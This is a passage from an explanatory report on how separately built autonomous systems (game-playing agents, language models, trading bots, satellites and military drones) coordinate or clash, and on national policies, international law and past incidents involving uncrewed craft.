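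Human partners had similar trouble. Twenty members of a board-game club, who weren't expert players, averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and 15.75 with an other-play agent. Even with the other-play agent, they lost all their lives in 45 percent of games.

Later work has surpassed these scores. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), separately trained agents using an ordinary training method achieved close to perfect Hanabi scores together, beating all the specialised methods. The researchers raised the reward that agents receive for varying their choices during training, which discourages them from settling early on an arbitrary convention. After training, each agent takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. Hayler and colleagues put the best results between separately trained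 agents at more than 24 points.

The method has a drawback in other games. Forkel and colleagues report that in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, a reward for variety large enough to make all the agents converge on compatible ways of playing also made them play extremely badly.

Most of these experiments pair agents trained with the same code from different random starting points, but two navies' systems would differ much more. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested the effect of some larger differences. They wrote 22 versions of an other-play training program that differed in technical details such as network type and learning schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. In the remaining 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners they had not trained with from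 the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

That result suggests that rival systems might be made compatible without exchanging code, because agreeing on a training principle was enough. But one team wrote all 22 versions, all of them followed the same principle, and the test used a single game. A navy also can't discard the rival craft that perform badly.

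### Language models from different developers

Hayler and colleagues came closer to the case of separately built systems by testing large language models from five companies. They told the models they would be scored with unfamiliar partners. In one set of tests the models wrote complete programs for playing a game, and in another they chose each move during play.

Their simplest game has two players, Alice and Bob, with a wall between them. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side without losing points, but they have never agreed whether the light means cat or dog. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, so they are certain to finish with 5. Either player can instead quit, which earns a point or less.

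With a stranger, removing the wall is the best choice. If Alice uses the light and the two sides' conventions are independent, they agree half the time, and the average score is (10 − 10)/2 = 0. The programs mostly used the light anyway.

| Who plays together | Average score | Games scoring zero or less | Average score with shared principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves of one program | 9.75 | 0% | 5.50 |
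| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 37% | 4.55 |
| Programs by different companies' models | −0.51 | 51% | 4.46 |

Programs from different companies did about as well together as a coin toss. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so paired "cat" with "on", although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, which gave the opposite code. Either code would work if both players used it, and each looks obvious to whoever thought of it. The researchers point out that strict alphabetical order would not be a safe convention either, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

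The last column shows the effect of adding a short text to every model's instructions, telling it to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention or division of roles. With this text, the programs lost almost half of their score when playing with themselves and gained about 5 points when playing with strangers. When models chose their moves one at a time, all 16 pairings of four models from different companies scored exactly 5 with the text, although each pairing played only five games.

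Shared principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, copies of GPT-5.2 without the text learned a code as they played and averaged about 83 points. With the text, they took the safe option every time and got 50. In another game, two players have to cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14 percent of games without the text and in 30 percent with it, because each copy waited for the other to go first, the same problem the Waymo cars had.

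Hayler and colleagues also turned the Waymo case into a game, in which two players have to swap places through a tunnel whose middle fits only one. Programs written by different companies' models failed 17 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the two halves of one program. Two programs written by the same model failed 20 percent of the time, so buying from a single supplier would not have solved the problem. Models that chose each move during play did much better here with copies of themselves, failing in at most 2 percent of games, which suggests that being able to react to the other player matters a great deal in navigation problems.

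Newer models did not reliably do better. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of trials, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11 percent. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its lowest reasoning setting but removed it in 74 percent of trials at its highest.

Other studies of language models have found no such collapse. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini agent with weaker o4-mini agents scored between the two models' averages, which were 14.9 for Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for o4-mini. This evidence is preliminary, according to the study. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated with partly conflicting goals, and mixed pairs did better than pairs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8 percent on the study's measure of joint efficiency,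 compared with 68.2 percent for two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63.7 percent for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The advantage shrank as the agents' goals became more compatible.

Differences between the tasks can explain why these findings seem to conflict. Hanabi lasts for many turns, so players can recover from a misunderstanding, and negotiators can explain what they want. The cat-and-dog game allows only one ambiguous signal and one guess. Craft that pass each other slowly, with a working radio and time to correct a mistake, are more like the negotiators. Vehicles that meet underwater and have to interpret a burst of sonar noise are more like Alice and Bob in the cat-and-dog game.

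None of these games includes weapons, deception or a player who benefits from the other's loss. They are most informative about collisions, which rivals usually both want to avoid, and much less informative about whether a craft will open fire. They show that a shared goal and a warning about unfamiliar partners are sometimes not enough for separately built systems to coordinate. Developers don't yet routinely check for this problem. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents behave with one another's, and proposes neutral environments for such tests.

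### Two runaway loops

Runaway feedback between separately written programs has happened in commerce. In April 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. He followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. About once a day, one seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program then set its own to 1.270589 times the first's. In each round, both prices were multiplied by

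0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The higher price peaked at about $23.7 million, plus $3.99 for shipping, before one of the sellers evidently stepped in.

Each rule made commercial sense. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. The loop required both programs, so neither seller would have found it by testing its own program against a competitor with a fixed price of $100. The first program would have stayed at $99.83 and the second at $127.06.

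The price rise was also slow. A price that starts at $50 takes about 55 rounds to reach $23.7 million, or nearly two months at one round a day. People had time to intervene but apparently weren't looking, and a similar problem could go unnoticed on craft that spend weeks out of contact. Either seller alone could have stopped the rise by setting a maximum price.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. According to a joint report published that September by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began rapidly trading them with one another.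 That raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Researchers still dispute how much the investor's program contributed to the crash.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the futures price recovered. The pause didn't cover individual shares, and some kept falling for several minutes, a few to a cent. SIPRI puts the cost of the crash at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, although prices regained most of the loss that afternoon.

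The pause worked on the futures because every order passed through one exchange that could hold them all at once, and because traders could safely do nothing for five seconds. Scharre pointed out that rival navies have no such exchange. The nearest equivalent would be to program two boats to each stop and wait after a certain number of interactions, but a boat that stops first may look like an easy target.

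### Automatic avoidance in orbit

Satellites come closest to a working example, because some that avoid collisions automatically already encounter satellites from other companies and countries. SpaceX's thousands of Starlink internet satellites use tracking data to predict close approaches and can move out of the way without a person approving each manoeuvre. This created a problem for other operators, such as NASA, whose satellites might move at the same time and swerve into the same path.

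Under an agreement NASA and SpaceX signed in March 2021, Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA's craft stay on course unless SpaceX tells the agency otherwise. Neither side had to hand over its software. The agreement assigns each side a role in an otherwise symmetrical meeting, something the players in the tunnel game lacked.

Assigning in advance which satellite moves becomes awkward when several operators have satellites that maneuver on their own. NASA has therefore used Starling, a group of four small satellites launched in 2023, to test automated coordination with SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The operators' systems share planned paths and determine which satellite will move, somewhat like the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, which has one aircraft climb while the other descends. NASA and SpaceX took part willingly, and both had engineers who could correct a fault.

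In December 2021 China told the United Nations that its crewed space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. It said that one of the satellites had been manoeuvring continuously and that the intent was unknown. The United States replied that it had found no significant risk of collision. Both governments could track the objects, but they disagreed about whether there had been any danger.

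In December 2025 Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, complained that a satellite just launched from Jiuquan in north-west China had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 kilometres. As far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with the operators of satellites already in orbit. CAS Space, the Chinese launch company, answered that it chooses its launch times to avoid known objects and that the approach happened almost 48 hours after its rocket released the satellites.

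Satellites should be easier to coordinate than drones. Their paths are usually predictable for days ahead, outsiders can track them, and nobody in these cases was trying to hide or to test the other's reactions. Starlink satellites could move by themselves in the encounters with both NASA and China, but only NASA had an arrangement with Starlink under which each side knew who would move and could reach the other.

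## What do national rules and international law settle?

NASA and SpaceX agreed in advance which side's satellites would move. If two armed forces have no such agreement for their uncrewed craft, general international law and each state's own policy on autonomy govern an encounter. Both cover weapons and their targets at length but contain very little about encounters between two machines.

### National policies

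The United States has published the most detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the January 2023 edition as the latest. That edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and a weapon may pick its own targets if three senior officials approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in urgent cases.

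The directive's testing rules come closer to addressing encounters. Test teams must show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. They must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, meaning conduct that nobody programmed and that appears only when the system runs. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commanders intended must break off or ask an operator. If the expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon may need a new senior review. A conscientious team could see these rules as a reason to test its vehicles against an autonomous opponent, but the directive doesn't require it to, because it never mentions meeting another state's uncrewed craft.

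The directive allows force in defence of an uncrewed craft. A weapon that protects a deployed uncrewed craft by targeting equipment rather than people needs no senior review if an operator can step in and stop it. Non-lethal, non-kinetic measures against equipment, which would include jamming, are also exempt. If state B in Deeks's scenario had followed American rules, it would have needed no senior review to field a vehicle that only jammed. Its missile-armed vehicles would have needed review, because nobody ashore could have stopped them while they were underwater and out of contact.

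The reviewers might still have approved them. One aim of the directive is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. B's vehicles attacked something that had just fired in their direction, as B had designed them to do.

Unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether. That leaves out surveillance vessels such as the Saildrone in the September 2026 clash off Iran.

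On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also orders intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens the United States, but it contains no instruction on how American craft should behave when they meet foreign ones.

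Congress may add its own rules. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require incident reporting.

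Project teams don't always follow existing policies. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials who answered its survey said that their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. A navy would need such monitoring to learn that its craft react badly to another state's. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the 2021 principles are separate from Directive 3000.09.

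China set out its position in a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2022. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features:

- They are lethal.
- No person controls them at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn in use and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon needs all five features to count, the ban would barely restrict China, since hardly any commander would want such a weapon. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous if they are reliable and people can suspend them at any time. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact for a week fits neither category well, because nobody can suspend it but it may discriminate perfectly between targets. China has since said that it would support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe. In November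 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither statement helps a frigate captain decide how to respond to a Chinese drone.

Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and it voted against UN resolutions on them in 2023 and 2024. In its papers for the Geneva talks, it accepts that people must keep control of such weapons but wants each state to choose how. Its examples of control include making the weapon more reliable, limiting its targets, area and time of use, and keeping a way to deactivate it. Russia could therefore describe a drone with a preset patrol area and no radio link as under human control.

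Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which took effect in November 2024. It covers military AI in general and requires teams to assess risks and test systems throughout their service life. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the publication sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", and wider British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Under that policy, involvement can mean supervising a system live or setting its limits beforehand. Britain's rules on self-defence are in its rules of engagement, which the Ministry of Defence does not publish.

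China and Russia have published nothing on testing as detailed as the Pentagon's directive, and no rules on when an uncrewed craft may defend itself. All four states endorse some form of human control, but could mean quite different things by it. Their standards also concern the relationship between a state's own people and its own machines, so a navy could meet any of them without considering what its vessel would do if a foreign vessel blocked its path.

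### When is an uncrewed vessel a warship?

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets four conditions for a warship. It must belong to a state's armed forces, bear that state's external marks, have a commissioned officer in command, and be "manned by a crew" under military discipline. An uncrewed vessel can meet the first two with the right paperwork and markings, but lawyers disagree about whether it can meet the other two.

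Read literally, the convention's definition of a warship excludes a vessel with nobody aboard, because it has no crew. The US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations takes the opposite view, that an officer and crew can command and man a vessel remotely or by other means. (The United States never joined the convention but treats most of its navigation rules as customary law.) The American view has some support in the definition's origin, a 1907 treaty on turning merchant ships into warships. That treaty was meant to ensure that a government answered for any ship that fought in its name, and an officer ashore can serve that purpose. The argument is weaker for a vessel that has been out of contact for two weeks, because it is hard to say in what sense the officer still commands it.

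The dispute matters because a warship on the high seas has complete immunity from the jurisdiction of every state except its own, so a foreign navy may not board, search or seize it. Article 96 gives the same immunity to any ship that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. It does not require a crew, so an uncrewed survey vessel could be immune without being a warship.

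The convention doesn't define "ship", however. Few people would dispute that the 42-metre Seahawk is one, but a glider the size of a canoe is harder to classify. When a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider from the sea off the Philippines in December 2016, the Pentagon called it a sovereign immune vessel and Beijing called it an unidentified device. Which description is right determines whether the crew violated the immunity of a US government vessel or picked up a hazard to shipping.

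A vessel's legal status also affects what it may do. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships and military aircraft may carry out attacks at sea. A navy that puts missiles on an uncrewed vessel therefore has good reason to call it a warship, and its rival has an incentive to dispute that status.

The rule is much clearer close to a foreign coast. Under Article 20, submarines "and other underwater vehicles" must travel on the surface and show their flag in another state's territorial sea. A drone that crosses the 12-mile line submerged and without permission breaks this rule, whether or not it is a warship. This breach alone doesn't give the coastal state a right to sink it on sight.

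### Permission and due regard in the air

The absence of a crew causes less trouble in air law. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on aviation, treats any aircraft in military service as a state aircraft, with or without a pilot. A non-binding 2009 manual on air warfare, written by legal experts, accepts that a military aircraft's crew may control it remotely or program it in advance.

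Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another state without that state's special authorisation. The convention otherwise applies mostly to civil aircraft, but Article 3(c) also forbids state aircraft, including military ones, to enter foreign airspace without permission, so a military drone needs consent whichever article applies. The main disagreements are about where the border runs and whether the drone crossed it on purpose, though a crossing caused by a navigation fault is still unauthorised.

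State aircraft need no other state's permission to fly over the high seas, and the civil rules of the air don't bind them. But Article 3(d) of the Chicago Convention requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write regulations for their state aircraft. A state may therefore send a drone across an airline route without following civil procedures, but it must find some way to keep the drone clear of airliners.

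Due regard in this sense protects only civil aircraft. If a Chinese and an American military drone converge over the Philippine Sea, neither has a duty to the other under Article 3(d). The law of the sea has a broader duty of due regard, which requires states to heed each other's rights and freedoms in economic zones and on the high seas. That duty would cover the two drones, but it doesn't specify which should turn or how far apart they must stay. An engineer can't program "due regard" until someone defines it as a distance and a manoeuvre. The collision regulations for ships are more specific.

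### May an empty craft defend itself?

In law, the right of self-defence belongs to the state that owns a drone, not to the drone itself. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and the state exercises it when its drone shoots back. Soldiers are also allowed to protect their own lives, but this justification does not apply to drones.

An attack on equipment alone can probably trigger the right of self-defense. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes attacks on another state's sea and air forces, without requiring casualties. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice left open the possibility that mining a single military vessel could be enough. That vessel had a crew, though, and the court has held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States rejects that threshold and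 claims a right to respond to any unlawful use of force. It could therefore consider itself entitled to defend a small drone where many other states would see only property damage.

Even where a right of self-defence exists, the response has to be necessary and proportionate, and here it matters most that the drone has no crew. A frigate's captain who waits to see whether an approaching boat is hostile risks the crew's lives, while a navy that programs its drone to wait risks some money and perhaps some secrets. The drone can usually retreat, sound a warning or wipe its memory before using force. If the boat's crew are only trying to put a line aboard, they may be violating the vessel's immunity, but most lawyers would not call that an armed attack, and killing them to save a sensor would be very hard to justify.

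Deeks sees no violation when a state lets its soldiers respond to a hostile act, but finds it less clear that a state may build an underwater vehicle to fire at anything that shoots at or near it, since no human life is at risk. The American exemption for defending uncrewed craft does not resolve this, because it determines which officials must approve a weapon, and the weapon must still comply with international law. The exemption also covers only equipment as a target, a limit that is hard to apply to a speedboat with four people in it.

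### Responsibility for the fight in Deeks's scenario

When a state's software uses force by mistake, international law doesn't settle how careful the state had to be. The UN Charter doesn't specify a standard of care, and neither do the general rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission drew up in 2001. Deeks, who considers three standards, therefore calls her conclusions tentative.

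Under *strict liability*, a state breaks the law whenever it uses force in self-defence against an attack that did not happen, however careful it was. The words "if an armed attack occurs" can support this reading, but state practice is evidence against it. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner that it had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. The United States suggested that such an error might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree.

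Under the standard of *objective reasonableness*, the question is whether the state acted in good faith and as a careful state would have done with the information it had at the time. For an autonomous weapon, most of the relevant decisions are made long before it fires. Deeks would look at the quality of the training data, the testing, and whether the state considered that others were building autonomous systems too. She would also look at the legal review, in which a state checks whether humanitarian law would prohibit a new weapon. No international rule sets a minimum standard for passing this review. She adds three conditions for deployment, which she concedes are somewhat controversial: the state should have very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers try to break into it, and test it against an adversarial system.

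States might reply that no reasonable government does all these checks. Since reasonableness depends partly on what governments actually do, they could make that reply true by skipping the checks. Deeks argues that states should then accept a higher standard, *abundance of caution*, which includes the checks, as they sometimes do for environmental hazards whose risks are uncertain.

She doesn't apply strict liability to the underwater fight, so the first result below is an inference from her account of the standard.

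| Standard | State A, which fired warning shots | State B, which sank A's vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Probably not responsible, if warning shots are not a use of force | Probably responsible, because no armed attack had occurred |
| Objective reasonableness | Probably acted unreasonably | Probably acted unreasonably |
| Abundance of caution | Fell short | Fell short |

The reasonableness results are less clear than they look, because each side has a defence. In the American view a warning shot isn't a use of force, and Deeks finds nothing inherently unlawful in a vehicle that answers jamming with warning shots inside its own state's territorial sea. But A's vehicles met B's just outside A's territorial sea. Deeks also doubts that jamming should trigger warning shots without a gentler warning first, which counts against A. Deeks adds that a warning shot works only if the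 other side understands it, so firing one may no longer be reasonable if underwater vehicles can't reliably recognise it.

State B has the better excuse for its actions in the encounter, because its vehicles were in international waters, where nearby shots could reasonably look like a hostile act. B's conduct is therefore hard to judge on its own. Deeks bases the judgment on an earlier failure by both states, which knew that other navies were deploying underwater vehicles but did not prepare to meet one. If they had tested against adversarial systems, they would have set a higher threshold for reacting to an apparent threat.

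Either state might plead force majeure, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible. The defence fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. Deeks rejects it mainly because such clashes are now foreseeable. The other conditions look just as hard to meet. The states themselves gave the instructions to jam, warn and fire, and only B's own programming prevented its vehicles from holding their fire.

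The plea would be stronger after sabotage. In the scenario where B corrupts A's training data, A's vehicles fire missiles at a third country's cruise ship and naval operations centre. If B corrupted the data before A's legal review, A should probably have caught it. If B broke in after the review, despite reasonable security, A could argue that the intrusion was beyond its control. A critic could answer that anyone who deploys such vehicles accepts the risk of hacking.

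All of this assumes that someone can establish the facts. Deeks would put the burden of proof on the state whose system made the mistake. To meet it, A or B would have to show how it trained and tested its vehicles, which navies want to keep secret. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Deeks still thinks an agreed standard would be useful in practice. If governments knew beforehand how the law would treat a machine's error, the victim state's reaction might be more predictable, and an accident would be less likely to grow into a war.

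Deeks finds that neither side violated humanitarian law, assuming each had reviewed its weapons properly. This law governs how states fight and above all protects civilians. A's warning shots hit nothing, and B's missiles sank military targets.

### The Geneva talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons belong to the same body of law. States hold them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules, and in September 2026 it agreed on a text for the treaty's review conference. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts reached consensus on the elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

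The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ended after four the next morning. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed because the convention works by consensus and one objection can block a decision. Diplomats cited by InfoCom, a Greek news site, said that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, although it is fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones.

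The result was a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" and says the path to a binding instrument is still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before. The new mandate goes further than discussion, because the experts are now supposed to produce an instrument, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

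These talks have not addressed encounters between rival machines. The experts' drafts from 2024 and 2025 cover how a weapon selects and attacks its targets, human control over it, and the responsibility of its users. The dispute in November was over whether such rules should be binding. The rules would not cover an unarmed drone, even if it rammed a foreign vessel, or settle which of two craft should give way.

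Some measures in the drafts could still help indirectly, such as limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on where and for how long it may operate. Deeks's two fleets met just outside A's territorial sea, so a limit that kept A's vehicles within those waters could have prevented the fight. But A would have set that limit itself, and might well have set it further out.

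## Do incidents involving uncrewed craft escalate?

The law gives a government wide discretion over how to respond when a rival seizes, rams or shoots down one of its uncrewed craft. Analysts disagree about whether such incidents are likely to escalate. Some fear that machines could escalate a minor clash into war before people can intervene. Others think that uncrewed craft let states confront each other without bloodshed, because a government can accept the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew.

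People fear escalation partly because of the machine-speed exchanges that Scharre and others describe. CNAS adds a reason that would apply even if people made every decision. In naval missile warfare, the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, so a commander who expects an attack has a strong incentive to strike first. If a surveillance drone vanished during a crisis, its loss could look like the start of an attack, since an attacker would want to blind the other side first.

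In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg makes the fullest case that states respond with restraint. He argues that losing a drone gives leaders little reason to cripple the rival's forces and angers them less than losing a crew would, so they take fewer risks in response. They can also keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about a dead or captured crew.

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace near the Syrian border, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet near the same border, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is unusually close because the two incidents involved the same states and the same border, only weeks apart. However, the jet was the second aircraft Russia had lost there, and a government that has ignored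 one loss may feel less able to ignore the next.

### What governments did after losing a craft

In December 2016 the Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two underwater gliders off Subic Bay in the Philippines when a boat from a Chinese navy ship took one of them. Nobody was steering the glider, which followed a programmed path and surfaced now and then to report by satellite. The Bowditch's crew asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it. The United States protested, but neither side threatened force, and five days after taking the glider China handed it to a US destroyer near the same place.

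The most dangerous case began on 20 June 2019, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. Operators on the ground were flying the drone, which was worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off about a day after the shootdown. He said an estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been aboard. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead of the strikes.

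The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident stayed small because the aircraft was a drone. That is probably right, but it understates the danger. The American president had approved an attack that he expected to kill 150 people over the loss of a drone, and he changed his mind late. Iran had apparently also considered whether its target had a crew. One of its commanders said his forces had also tracked an American patrol plane with about 35 people aboard and chosen not to fire at it.

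Iran seized Saildrones, a type of uncrewed surveillance vessel, twice in 2022. They were operating under contract to the US Navy, with people supervising them remotely. In late August, an Iranian ship in the Persian Gulf began towing one away. A US patrol ship and a helicopter approached and stayed close, and the Iranians cut the towline after about four hours. Days later, an Iranian warship in the Red Sea hauled two more aboard, and the Iranians said they were a hazard to shipping. The warship put them back in the water the next day, after two US destroyers had arrived. American officials said their cameras were missing.

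The US Navy recovered all three Saildrones without firing, but it had to send crewed ships to do so. This turned an encounter with an uncrewed vessel into an hours-long one between armed crews, which put lives at risk as well as equipment.

In March 2023 two Russian fighters harassed a remotely piloted US MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea. According to The Conversation, the drone's video shows a fighter apparently spraying it with fuel and then deliberately colliding with it. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, called the harassment intentional but was not sure that the contact was. The damaged drone came down in international waters. Russia denied that its jet had touched the drone and blamed the crash on the drone's own sharp manoeuvre.

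Washington summoned the Russian ambassador, published the video and telephoned Moscow. Russia decorated its pilots involved in the incident. American surveillance flights resumed within days, reportedly farther from Crimea. The incident didn't escalate, but Russia had some reason to think the harassment had worked.

The India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025 is harder to classify because drones were one step in a larger fight. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and on 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan with missiles. Both sides then sent drones across the border for several nights. India said Pakistan had used 300 to 400 in one night. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones, many of them Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area and dive onto a target. A Harop can be directed by an operator or home in on a radar's signal by itself. On 10 May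 each side attacked the other's air bases. The two armies' chiefs of operations spoke by telephone the same day, and a ceasefire followed.

The drones India and Pakistan used on those nights may have let both governments hit back without sending pilots over the border, which bought time for mediators, or they may have kept the exchange going until one side used larger weapons. The sequence of events fits either explanation, and it can't show what the two governments would have done without drones. The effects of a mistake there could also spread beyond the region. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists India and Pakistan as a high-risk pair because opposing great powers now back them for the first time.

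In September 2026, in another confrontation with Iran over a Saildrone, American forces destroyed two small boats that, by the US account, were trying to seize it. The craft and the attempt were of the same kind as in 2022, but in 2026 the two countries had been at war. The restraint in 2022 therefore owed at least as much to the politics of the time as to the lack of a crew. The case also weakens the idea that uncrewed craft prevent bloodshed, because people have to approach a vessel to seize it and are in danger if its owner defends it.

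On the night of 25 April 2026, Russia sent a group of 15 attack drones towards Ukrainian targets near Romania. Drones of this type normally fly to coordinates stored before launch. Two British Typhoon fighters took off from a Romanian base. The Aviationist's *British Eurofighter Typhoons Scrambled to Engage Russian Drones Near the Romania–Ukraine Border* (2026) reports that their pilots had permission to engage and had picked up a target on radar over Ukraine. They did not fire. One drone crashed in the Romanian city of Galați, where it destroyed a house extension and an electricity pole but hurt nobody.

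News media around the world then reported that the British jets had shot down Russian drones. UK Defence Journal (2026) traces the confusion to a Romanian statement that mentioned the permission to engage and then explosions across the border. Britain's defence ministry said the jets had not fired at anything and had stayed out of Ukrainian airspace, and Romania issued a second statement. If the first reports had been true, a NATO member would have fired on Russian weapons over Ukraine. The ministry could correct the reports quickly because it could ask the two pilots. After a clash between uncrewed craft, it would depend on recorded data, which may be on the seabed or in the other side's hands.

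### When nobody knows whose drone it is

The governments in these cases mostly knew whose craft they were dealing with, but the crew of a Royal Air Force Voyager tanker did not. On 18 February 2026 they were refuelling a Typhoon over the North Sea when something small passed overhead from east to west. UNN's *Mysterious drones spotted twice by the British Air Force during exercises*, which relays an investigation by The Telegraph, says the pilot judged it to be 100 to 150 feet above the two aircraft. He ducked, then told the radar controller it was probably a drone, and the controller replied that nothing was visible on the screen. The RAF reported another near miss within days.

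The UK Airprox Board, which assesses near misses, lists the object as unknown and puts the encounter at about 16,000 feet, in good visibility, 32 nautical miles off Cromer, Norfolk. Press reports gave 17,000 feet. Both figures are around 40 times the usual British height limit for small drones, so a lost hobby drone is an unlikely explanation. But a pilot's glimpse of a small object at a closing speed of hundreds of miles an hour is weak evidence that it was a drone at all. According to UNN, defence experts had linked other drones, over US airbases in eastern England, to a Russian ship offshore, which is grounds for suspicion but doesn't establish where this object came from.

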